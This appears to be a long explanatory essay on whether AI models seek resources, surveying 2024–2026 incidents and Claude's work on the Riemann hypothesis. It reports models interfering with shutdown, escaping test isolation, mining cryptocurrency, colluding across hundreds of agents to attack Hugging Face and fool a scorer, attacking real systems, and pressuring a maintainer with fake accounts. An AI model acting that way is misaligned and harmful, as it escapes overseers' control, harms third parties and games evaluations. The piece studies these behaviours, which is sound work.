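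Even a full report of good conduct on these problems would only weakly test the argument for seizing computers, because the evidence from these projects is mainly about models whose budgets turned out to be enough. OpenAI's agents also worked on other Millennium problems, which they hadn't solved when the staff moved them to Navier–Stokes. Their behaviour on those problems would be a better test, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe it.

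## Models that took resources nobody had given them, 2024 to 2026

The best evidence on whether models seek resources comes from cases in which they faced an obstacle. In several of these, the task was broken or impossible, or the model was about to run out of time, and some models took things within reach that nobody had offered them. Current models therefore do sometimes seek resources, although they have mostly taken access to other people's systems and only rarely computing power.

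### A broken test, a time limit and a shutdown warning

OpenAI connected an early case with instrumental convergence. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), its safety report on one of the first reasoning models, describes a hacking test in which o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret. When a bug stopped the program from starting, o1 explored the network, found that it could reach the system that ran the test, and got the secret from there. OpenAI considered this benign troubleshooting of the kind it would expect from a model. But it added that o1 had pursued its goal and, "when that goal proved impossible, it gathered more resources". OpenAI gave only this example and did not report how often such behavior occurred.

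A month earlier, the Japanese company Sakana AI had reported a milder case involving its AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The AI Scientist* that when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it kept starting new copies of itself until somebody intervened, though that looks more like a programming mistake than an attempt to get more computing power. The team recommended running such systems in stricter isolation.

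In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran tests in which models could take running time they had not been given. A model worked through a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, it received a warning that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem, so it could finish the series only by interfering with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told the model to allow itself to be shut down, o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs, and codex-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 12 of 100.

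Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that unclear instructions explained the result. The model had been told to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, but not which took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped interfering once the instructions gave the shutdown priority. The same change worked on o3. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), found that several newer models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to, at rates of up to 97% in some set-ups.

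DeepMind's explanation seems right for the original result, because a model trying to keep running would be unlikely to stop after one clarifying sentence. But the problem remains, because people often give instructions without ranking them, and when those instructions conflicted, o3 usually took more time.

### A training run that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest case of diverted computing power happened during the training of ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was teaching to write software and operate computers. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alarms early one morning about traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting. But the alarms recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, and their times matched episodes in which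 the agent was running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the suspicious actions itself.

The model had probed the company's internal network and, in one case, opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the team's control. It had also used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for this, and the tasks didn't require it. The team didn't publish how often it happened. They went through the logs of the whole dataset, sorted the unsafe behaviour into types, and created training examples in which an agent has a chance to do something similar but takes the safe route.

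Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) pointed out that cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy, so money would be a sensible instrumental goal for many of them. However, there is no sign that ROME had any plan for the money. ROME took computing power, as the machine in the scenario does, but apparently not for the same reason. It diverted the computing power from its own training to mining, which did nothing for the task. ROME may have been repeating a pattern from its training text, since public accounts of hacked servers often end with somebody mining cryptocurrency on them. This is a guess, but it would explain the mining even if the mining served no goal.

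### 1,200 agents and a test that many could not pass

OpenAI's case of July 2026 is much larger, and outside researchers have studied it in detail. ExploitGym is a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. It is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to expose the flag, so some tasks are impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% are. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in what followed were copies of an unreleased and very persistent research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public.

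OpenAI invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages through the shared store from which they downloaded software. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately.

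Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent had worked out how to calculate any task's flag without attacking anything, and another later confirmed that the method worked. The agents could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a second check would go through their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI hadn't included, so they didn't need most of what they took even to cheat.

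On 9 July agents took control of a computing environment that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it to access the internet more freely. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and they later read private records and shared them on the message board. On 13 July agents obtained administrator credentials for OpenAI's software store.

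How common this was depends on which agents one counts. The 1,200 agents on the message board were 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and a smaller share if it launched more. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Calculations that treat each agent as having its own small, independent chance of misconduct can be badly wrong, because once one copy of a model finds an opening and can tell the others, they may all use it.

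The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This partly fits the prediction that an agent has the strongest incentive to seize resources when it cannot succeed within its own budget. But some agents with solvable tasks also used the board, and nobody has published separate rates for the two groups.

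Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. These last two agents both used a stolen computing environment without similar hesitation. The investigators found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

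The attack faded after a large number of agents stopped at once early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. It also reported that agents had gone on to compromise more of its own infrastructure by 19 July, but the outside investigation didn't cover that period. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) considered the further compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face.

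### What the agents were after

The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
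| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In an interview about these motives (Patel 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*), Cotra said the agents did many things for the broad, opportunistic reasons that instrumental convergence describes, without a specific idea of how each would help them cheat. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. She thought this was much more noticeable than in earlier cases of reward hacking. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers had similarly broad reasons. It hoped that other agents' logs might contain something new, and reasoned that it had a large budget left and could help the others.

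The numbers partly support her claim. Two thirds of the agents had infrastructure or credentials among their goals, but rarely as the main one. When the AI classifier had to assign each agent one primary motive, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60%, finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, and everything else on the list for about 10%. General capabilities were apparently an instrumental goal for most agents, sought because they might eventually help somebody get a passing score.

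All these figures are rough. The investigators couldn't read all of the about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. They noticed that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't have time to check the classifications of motives carefully.

Some agents did not fit the scenario at all, because they agreed to risky experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents nearly out of budget and sometimes pressured them. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen its flag and assumed that the imaginary check would disqualify it, so it had little to lose. But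 an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents' training to collaborate might explain this behaviour.

### Claude on other people's systems

On 30 July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told to attack something, so the fault was that they attacked systems outside the exercise.

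Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which kept working on its assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done. To test whether the model attacked because it took the real systems for part of a simulation, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

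The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar result with the same model. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's tests manipulated people using invented human identities. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was trying to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

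In October 2026 Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had also introduced an automatic monitor, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

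Anthropic's figures from November 2026 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between models. Its researchers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment for running programs) and counted how often the models used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

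That is a large improvement within a few months, but 3.1% still matters for a model that people run in large groups. If each agent independently had that chance, a group of 22 would have about an even chance of containing at least one offender. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because the researchers had deliberately weakened the sandbox. But Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so part of the improvement could be caution about getting caught.

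### What the cases have in common

A compute budget or an isolated test environment constrains a model only if it works, and every one of these models could reach something it hadn't been offered. In several cases, the people in charge believed they had blocked access. OpenAI thought its agents were isolated from one another, and Anthropic thought its test environment was offline.

In most of the cases, something also blocked the task. o1's target had never started, the AI Scientist had run out of time, o3 faced a shutdown, and many of the ExploitGym agents had impossible tasks. ROME is the main exception. This doesn't prove that the obstacles caused the behaviour, because few of the researchers compared blocked and unblocked versions of the same task. Researchers are also more likely to investigate a model that set off an alarm than one that gave up quietly.

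Most cases involved only one agent, but large numbers of agents made the ExploitGym case much worse. Agents there shared credentials, divided up the work and passed on what they knew. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger token budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. Such handoffs partly defeat the purpose of a budget, because another agent can continue a project after the first reaches its limit.

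These incidents were still tiny compared with the Riemann hypothesis scenario. The largest involved one company's servers, a computing environment someone had rented, and parts of OpenAI's own systems. No agent built hardware, and nobody died. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for about five days and depended throughout on computers that OpenAI paid for and could switch off.

The goals also differed. The ExploitGym agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, which is a bounded goal, and they would presumably have stopped if they had been confident of getting it. But like the agent in Bostrom's argument about doubt, they already had the right answer and kept acquiring resources because they weren't sure it counted. Bostrom's agent responds to a tiny remaining chance of error, while the ExploitGym agents had a definite, if mistaken, reason to expect failure. Their case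 shows that a bounded goal doesn't by itself prevent an agent from making a large effort to take resources when it thinks success is still uncertain.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a similar AI would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff, or resisted being switched off, if that had been the easiest way to a good score. The vetoed email is slight evidence that some agents would have refused to manipulate the staff, but Mythos 5's fake accounts are evidence that others wouldn't have. The same post cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves on a task and a truly "rogue" one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. These cases are of the first, milder kind.

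### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking is the main rival to instrumental convergence as an explanation. On this view, the models took resources because training had rewarded similar behaviour, and they need not have worked out for themselves that resources are useful.

The history of OpenAI's research model strongly supports this explanation. According to Patel, in May 2026 OpenAI was training the model to collaborate and to keep trying at tasks that seemed impossible. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, for instance because they needed internet access that OpenAI had forgotten to provide. By 12 May some agents were exchanging messages through the software store, and on 26 May they found a way to the internet. Moody reports that on the same day OpenAI agents edited an old German-language wiki, which they were using as a message board, under a name that imitated its administrator's.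 Messages and internet access helped the agents score higher, so training reinforced their use, and by July the agents in the ExploitGym test were doing what had worked before.

Impossible tasks are especially likely to teach a model to cheat if OpenAI's training is at all like DeepSeek's, in which a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. Every success on an impossible task is a cheat, so the model can learn only cheating from it, whereas training on a solvable task also reinforces honest successes.

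Such lessons can also spread to other behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, describes a model that learned to cheat on the real coding tasks it was trained on. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though its trainers had taught it none of this. A habit of taking resources learned in training could plausibly spread to new situations in the same way.

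Reward hacking accounts well for the attempts to deceive a scorer and for the persistence of agents that had no legitimate way to succeed, but poorly for ROME's mining, which did nothing for its score. Nor does it explain the agents that sacrificed their own results well, unless their training had also rewarded the group's success. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, so they couldn't tell whether it was a learned habit or something the agents had worked out at the time.

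The two explanations are compatible. Training may have given the agents the goal of passing, and they may then have reasoned that credentials and internet access would help. Their written reasoning contains a lot of this thinking, including the remark that general capabilities could be useful to their peers. If taking resources is purely a habit, it should continue even when it is no longer useful. The agent that directed much of the work on the message board seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once others found no connection between the company's servers and the test. That looks more like calculation than habit, although the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards.

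Which explanation is right matters most for what developers should do. If the behaviour comes mainly from training, they can remove impossible tasks, check how a model got its answer, and give low scores to answers obtained by taking resources the model wasn't given. If it comes from capable agents working out that taking resources is useful, those measures may help less as the agents improve, because an agent can reach the same conclusion in situations its training never covered.

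## Claude and the Riemann hypothesis, August to November 2026

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, gave an unreleased research version of Claude roughly the instruction in the scenario when he asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it in that attempt, but Alpöge and Claude did in November, by a different method. The summer attempt is still more useful for judging the scenario, because Anthropic published a lot about what the model did when it couldn't do what it was asked.

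### Sumner's two sessions

According to Anthropic, Sumner used Claude Code, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer and start subagents, and he left the mathematical choices to Claude. In the first session, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked.

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes the second session in much more detail. Claude wrote the whole account from the logs, and no person edited it. The first session had used about a thousand short-lived subagents and left a file of 106 ideas that had passed their own tests. About ten days later, Sumner told Claude to resume its work and take "a big leap of faith" in its capabilities.

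*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) quotes Claude's reply. Claude had sorted the 106 ideas into restatements of known theorems, statements equivalent to the hypothesis, numerical checks that proved nothing, and near-tautologies. It wrote that believing harder wouldn't help, because a proof either survives review or doesn't, and "confidence is not an input to that". It said it would not report the hypothesis as solved without a proof that survived hostile review.

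Sumner pressed Claude again, and it agreed to make a full attempt. One copy of Claude acted as coordinator. It wrote instructions for subagents, read their final reports and decided what to start next, but did almost no mathematics itself. A subagent could see only its instructions and the files it was told to read. Most of the research subagents had to test their ideas on functions for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. If an argument seems to prove the hypothesis for those functions too, it must contain a mistake.

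The coordinator started 13 lines of attack within half an hour, three of them based on Sumner's suggestions. Sumner interrupted the first two subagents after two minutes. A few hours later the coordinator started five more lines. All of them either failed or reduced the problem to one at least as hard. Sumner took this as a sign that they were getting close to a solution. Claude corrected him, saying they had found the obstacle but not a way past it.

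When Sumner asked what steps would bring a proof closer, Claude listed six, from a tool for rejecting bad ideas up to the hypothesis itself. Sumner wrote, "Let's do all rungs now." Claude started work on all of them but warned him that the last two were long shots. By the next day, nearly all the results were negative, and Sumner asked for more ideas.

The coordinator started 60 subagents in this session, of which 58 ran. Half of the 60 worked on the hypothesis itself, without success, and another 13 checked results. Only two subagents contributed the central ideas of Claude's eventual result. The subagents ran 2,400 shell commands (text instructions to the computer), wrote hundreds of short programs, and downloaded 54 research papers to check whether anyone had already made the same discovery.

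### A result that nobody had asked for

Mathematicians have long tried to prove that at least a certain share of the zeros lies on the critical line. The best proven figure had been five twelfths, or about 41.7%, since 2020. Claude raised it to 67.2%, although Sumner had not asked for this and the coordinator had not planned it.

The coordinator had asked one subagent to look for an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line. The subagent found that the proposed method gave no information, but that a related calculation gave a lower limit on the number of zeros on the line.

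Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side as mirror images. The subagent built a large table of numbers from the primes and counted its positive eigenvalues. Each zero on the line can add at most one to this count, and so can each pair of zeros off the line. The subagent showed that the count is at least three quarters of the number of zeros, apart from an error that becomes negligible high up the line.

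If 100 zeros include p pairs off the line, the other 100 − 2p are on it, and the count is at most (100 − 2p) + p = 100 − p. Since the count must be at least 75, at most 25 pairs are off the line and at least 50 zeros are on it. This already beat the old record.

The coordinator told Sumner, "my prior is that it's wrong." Within ten minutes it had started three hostile reviewers, each checking for a different possible flaw and unable to read the others' work. The argument survived, although the reviewers found a gap that needed repair. Sumner later asked Claude to raise the figure to two thirds. Another subagent reached that by using the sizes of the eigenvalues as well as their number, and a better choice of test functions raised it to about 67.2%.

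None of this brought a proof of the hypothesis closer. Claude's paper notes that its result has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true, because it doesn't account for the remaining third of the zeros. The method can't account for more than about 68.2% of the zeros. Howlett wrote at the time that the problem was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

The second premise of the argument for seizing computers is that more computing power raises the chance of a proof. In this case, a thousand subagents and then another 58 made no visible progress towards one. Claude seems to have lacked an idea rather than hardware. More computing did raise the chance of an unexpected discovery, but the discovery that resulted would have been useless to a machine whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

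### Who wanted to keep going

Sumner did most of the pushing in his sessions with Claude, unlike in the story, where the machine presses on and nobody can stop it. Anthropic describes his later messages as mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and thinks they helped Claude get past its initial scepticism.

Claude had considerable freedom over how much computing to use. It chose how many subagents to start, and some of these started four more. It had said it would wait for all three reviewers before taking the first result further, but went ahead after two. Sumner had given Claude the ability to start subagents and wanted a large effort, so none of this was resource-seeking.

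Claude also left some computing unused. Sumner once asked it to guess his next request. It correctly guessed that he would ask for two thirds and judged the problem worth trying, but started work on it only when he asked, three minutes later. When the paper was nearly finished, Sumner offered a subagent to write the cover letter. Claude declined, saying it knew the result better than a new subagent would, and wrote the letter itself.

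These decisions, though small, don't fit an agent that sees no reason to limit its computing and always wants more. But Claude also had little reason to take more. Anthropic's post mentions no limit on tokens, and the owner kept asking for more work. An agent has the strongest incentive to seize computers when it can't succeed with what it has and its owner won't provide more. Sumner's sessions met the first condition but apparently not the second.

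### When Claude stopped checking

Bostrom's agent never stops checking its proof, because some doubt always remains, but Claude stopped with a great deal of doubt left. One of its reviewers was at least 99% sure of the new lemma behind the two-thirds result, but gave the whole result only about a 40% chance of being right, because it relied heavily on earlier steps that the reviewer hadn't examined. After ten separate reviews, the coordinator thought the result was probably true. It judged that it was "past the point where more of me looking at it adds information", and said that a human number theorist needed to check the result.

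This doesn't prove that Claude lacked the kind of goal Bostrom describes. Copies of one model are likely to overlook the same mistakes, so an eleventh review might have barely reduced the doubt. An agent that cared only about being right would also have wanted a different kind of reviewer by then, and a human expert was easy to get.

It is harder to explain why such an agent would have stopped working on the hypothesis when Sumner had asked for a proof and there still wasn't one. Claude wrote up the partial result, and the account describes no attempt to prolong the session. The session lasted 54 hours, and Claude had the final draft about 38 hours after Sumner's first message.

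Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, then studied the argument. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, read the paper. Claude worked with a third Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, to write the proof in Lean.

The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof, based on the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, works out at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, Sumner's sessions would have cost about $1,550. This estimate is rough because the Claude model was unreleased and had no public price. It also leaves out the cost of the text the subagents read, which could easily have exceeded the cost of what they wrote. Even at ten times the estimate, the attempt would have cost about $15,500, less than 2% of the $1 million prize.

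### Alpöge's six weeks

The Riemann hypothesis was still open at the beginning of October. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts on 6 October, with a result that OpenAI released that day. It ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of functions. Alpöge announced proofs of both hypotheses on 20 November.

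He describes a real collaboration in which he contributed most at the start. He had been trying to combine two different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He says that Claude amazed him dozens of times, and that the suggestion most likely to astonish other mathematicians was about the length of a certain chain of steps.

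This is one participant's account, and he wrote it within days of finishing. But Alpöge gives Claude much of the credit for the hardest part and admits that he doesn't yet understand everything in the proof. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end two days after its release.

The person set the goal and the early direction, and the model did a large share of the mathematics. The work resembled the scenario much less than Sumner's sessions had, because an expert steered it throughout towards an idea he already had. Sumner had given Claude only the problem, and the result was a different theorem.

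### Stepanov's method without multiplicity

The proof descends from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov invented for a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, which estimates how many solutions an equation has when only remainders matter. For example, if every number is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, the simpler version guarantees that the number of solutions to y² = x³ + x + 1 is within about 20 of 101.

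Stepanov's trick is to build a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every point he wants to count. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2, because the factor x − 2 appears three times. Mathematicians call this number the *multiplicity*. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, so if a polynomial of degree 1,100 is zero ten times over at every point, there are at most 110 points. Without the repetition, the bound would be 1,100, which is far too weak.

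Mathematicians normally show that a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it, which means calculating how fast it changes, and checking that the result is also zero at the same point. The original Riemann hypothesis is about whole numbers, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so nobody had managed to carry the method over.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift is a standard procedure that takes a function with one set of symmetries and produces a related function with another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition of a zero. The chain must grow as the proof covers more primes, and Claude suggested that for primes up to X, its length should be about the square root of X. For primes up to a million, that is about a thousand lifts.

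The chain gives an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes and their powers. If the limit is tight enough, the primes can't stray far from their expected distribution, and this forces the zeros onto the line. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the argument in the style of ordinary number theory. The version of 22 November runs to 265 pages and is unfinished. It derives the hypothesis from the limit on the sum and two other estimates, but the limit still rests on thirteen statements that the guide doesn't fully prove. The Lean code proves everything, but it is very hard for people to read.

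### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. Maier reports that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in 175,187 files, with no comments. A version in ordinary prose has about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge wrote of it, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". In his note he had put its length at more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later admitted this was a joke.

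He was probably right, because the Lean proof also turned out to be far longer than necessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The rewrite took five days to appear, and until then anyone judging from the first version how much machinery the theorem requires would have greatly overestimated it.

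The original proof was already certain by then. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same result. Rubinstein ran a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions that mathematicians using Lean normally accept. An independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on.

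Some of the slower checks were still running on 22 November. Four days later, six checkers, including Lean's own on its strictest settings, accepted the shorter proof, which settled any remaining doubt.

Several of these checks establish both that the theorem is proved and that Claude did not cheat to get it accepted. Breitner had considered that an AI optimizing only for the signal that it had finished might try to fool the checker. Volunteers searched the code for placeholders, added assumptions and shortcuts that bypass the kernel, and found none. They confirmed that the code's copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. They also rebuilt the code in a sandbox without network access and ran the final checks on an exported file that can't execute anything, so that malicious code in the proof couldn't interfere.

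In November, volunteers provided the computers and did most of the public checking because they wanted to know whether the theorem was true, whereas the agent in Bostrom's argument would take over computers to check its own work.

### What nobody outside Anthropic knows

Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing he used. The blogger had recently spent $1,300 on subscriptions and extra usage to get a much smaller result, and guessed, without inside information, that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. At the same prices, that would cost at least $1.3 million.

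The length of the code gives another rough estimate. If a line of Lean averages 15 tokens, the published proof contains about 260 million tokens, or eight times the total output of Sumner's sessions. At $50 per million, they would cost about $13,000. But Claude may not have written every line, since programs can generate repetitive code. And the failed attempts, which do not appear in the published files, could have taken many times more computing than the final text.

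The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, and neither shows who approved the spending. Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources. He may have had a fixed allowance, asked for more as he went along, or had no practical limit. The published material would not show whether Claude asked for more or started more subagents than he expected.

The larger gap concerns Claude's conduct. Alpöge released the note and the code without transcripts of his sessions. His timeline lists mathematical steps, but not which systems Claude could reach, what permissions it had, or whether a monitor ever blocked it. Anthropic's review of unintended actions by Claude came out on 9 October, three days after the timeline begins, so it can't cover most of this work.

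### The two cases beside the scenario

The table compares both cases with the story on the points that its argument depends on.

| | The machine in the story | Sumner's sessions | The November proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | A person asks for a proof, which becomes the machine's final goal | Sumner, who asked for an attempt on the hypothesis and later for a better partial result | Alpöge, who also set the early mathematical direction |
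| Who decided on more computing | The machine | Sumner decided whether to continue, and Claude chose how many subagents to start | Not public |
| What it used from outside | All the matter within reach | 54 downloaded papers, with no unauthorised access reported | Earlier mathematics, including a result from OpenAI, with no unauthorised access reported |
| How the work stopped | Perhaps never, because some doubt always remains | Claude recommended a human reader with the hypothesis still unproved | Alpöge released the finished Lean proof |
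| Who did the checking | The machine, without end | Claude's subagents, then four mathematicians, with a Lean proof as well | Lean, run by volunteers and university mathematicians |

The comparison is weakest in the first row. Both men gave Claude a task, but the request doesn't show what Claude's final goals were, or whether it had any. A model that had learned to do what its user wants would have behaved much as Claude did in Sumner's sessions, and so would one that had learned to produce work that reviewers approve of. The sessions are mainly evidence against a third possibility, that asking a model for a proof gives it an overriding goal of obtaining one.

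The fourth premise of the argument, that the AI can get more computing than its owners gave it, was at least partly true in Sumner's sessions. The subagents could run commands, and some could use the internet. Models with this kind of access have got into other people's systems before. No published source describes how well Anthropic had closed off its own network, so Claude may have had an easy way to take more computing or no way at all.

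### None reported and none occurred

There is no public report in either case that Claude took computing power, money or access it hadn't been given. The lack of a report doesn't prove that Claude took none, and this absence is weaker evidence in one case than in the other.

The evidence for Sumner's second session is fairly good. Claude's account draws on the complete logs and includes unflattering details, such as wrong forecasts and two places where the coordinator credited the wrong subagent with an idea. Anthropic also lists detailed transcripts among the documents it released, and Claude's paper offers the complete transcript of the session. Leaving out a serious incident would therefore have been risky.

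But the logs were studied to find out where the mathematical ideas came from, and the account doesn't mention any search for misconduct. The model that wrote the account was also describing its own work. During the session, Sumner saw even less than the coordinator, which rarely opened its subagents' files and relied on their final messages. If a subagent did something improper and left it out of its report, the coordinator could easily have missed it.

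The number of subagents also limits what a clean record could establish. If each of the 58 had independently had the 3.1% chance of using outside credentials or files that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2 in its weakened sandbox, there would have been an 84% chance of at least one case. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance would have been only 25%. A careful search that found nothing would therefore be decent evidence against a 3.1% rate, but almost none against a 0.5% rate. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for OpenAI's agents in July, because Claude's subagents had no message board and couldn't see one another.

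The first session used about a thousand subagents, but the account includes almost nothing about how they behaved. If each subagent had only a one in 1,000 chance of an incident, there would still have been about a 63% chance of at least one.

The checks rule out a faked proof in November. The absence of reports is only weak evidence against other misconduct, because nobody has published the records in which an incident would appear. Any resources Claude took were too few for the outside world to notice, which excludes the catastrophe but not smaller violations, such as borrowing a password or using an unapproved server.

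## What commentators concluded from the proof

Most people who commented on the proof in late November asked what else an AI could do if it could do this, and paid little attention to whether Claude had taken anything it wasn't given. They treated the Riemann hypothesis as a mark of capability, which adds a fourth reading to the forecast, the argument and the warning. On this reading, an AI that can prove the theorem is probably close to being dangerous, however well it behaved while proving it.

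### Yudkowsky's canary

Shortly after the announcement, Yudkowsky stated this view in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Miners used to carry canaries because carbon monoxide affects the birds before it affects people. In the same way, the proof is harmless in itself but could signal danger nearby.

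He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. A researcher with an idea for training language models more efficiently can train a small model that way and measure its *perplexity* on text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are about as uncertain as an even choice among ten words. A program can calculate this without anyone's judgement, much as Lean can check a proof. An AI could therefore practise inventing training methods as it practises proving theorems, though each attempt would take far more computing to score.

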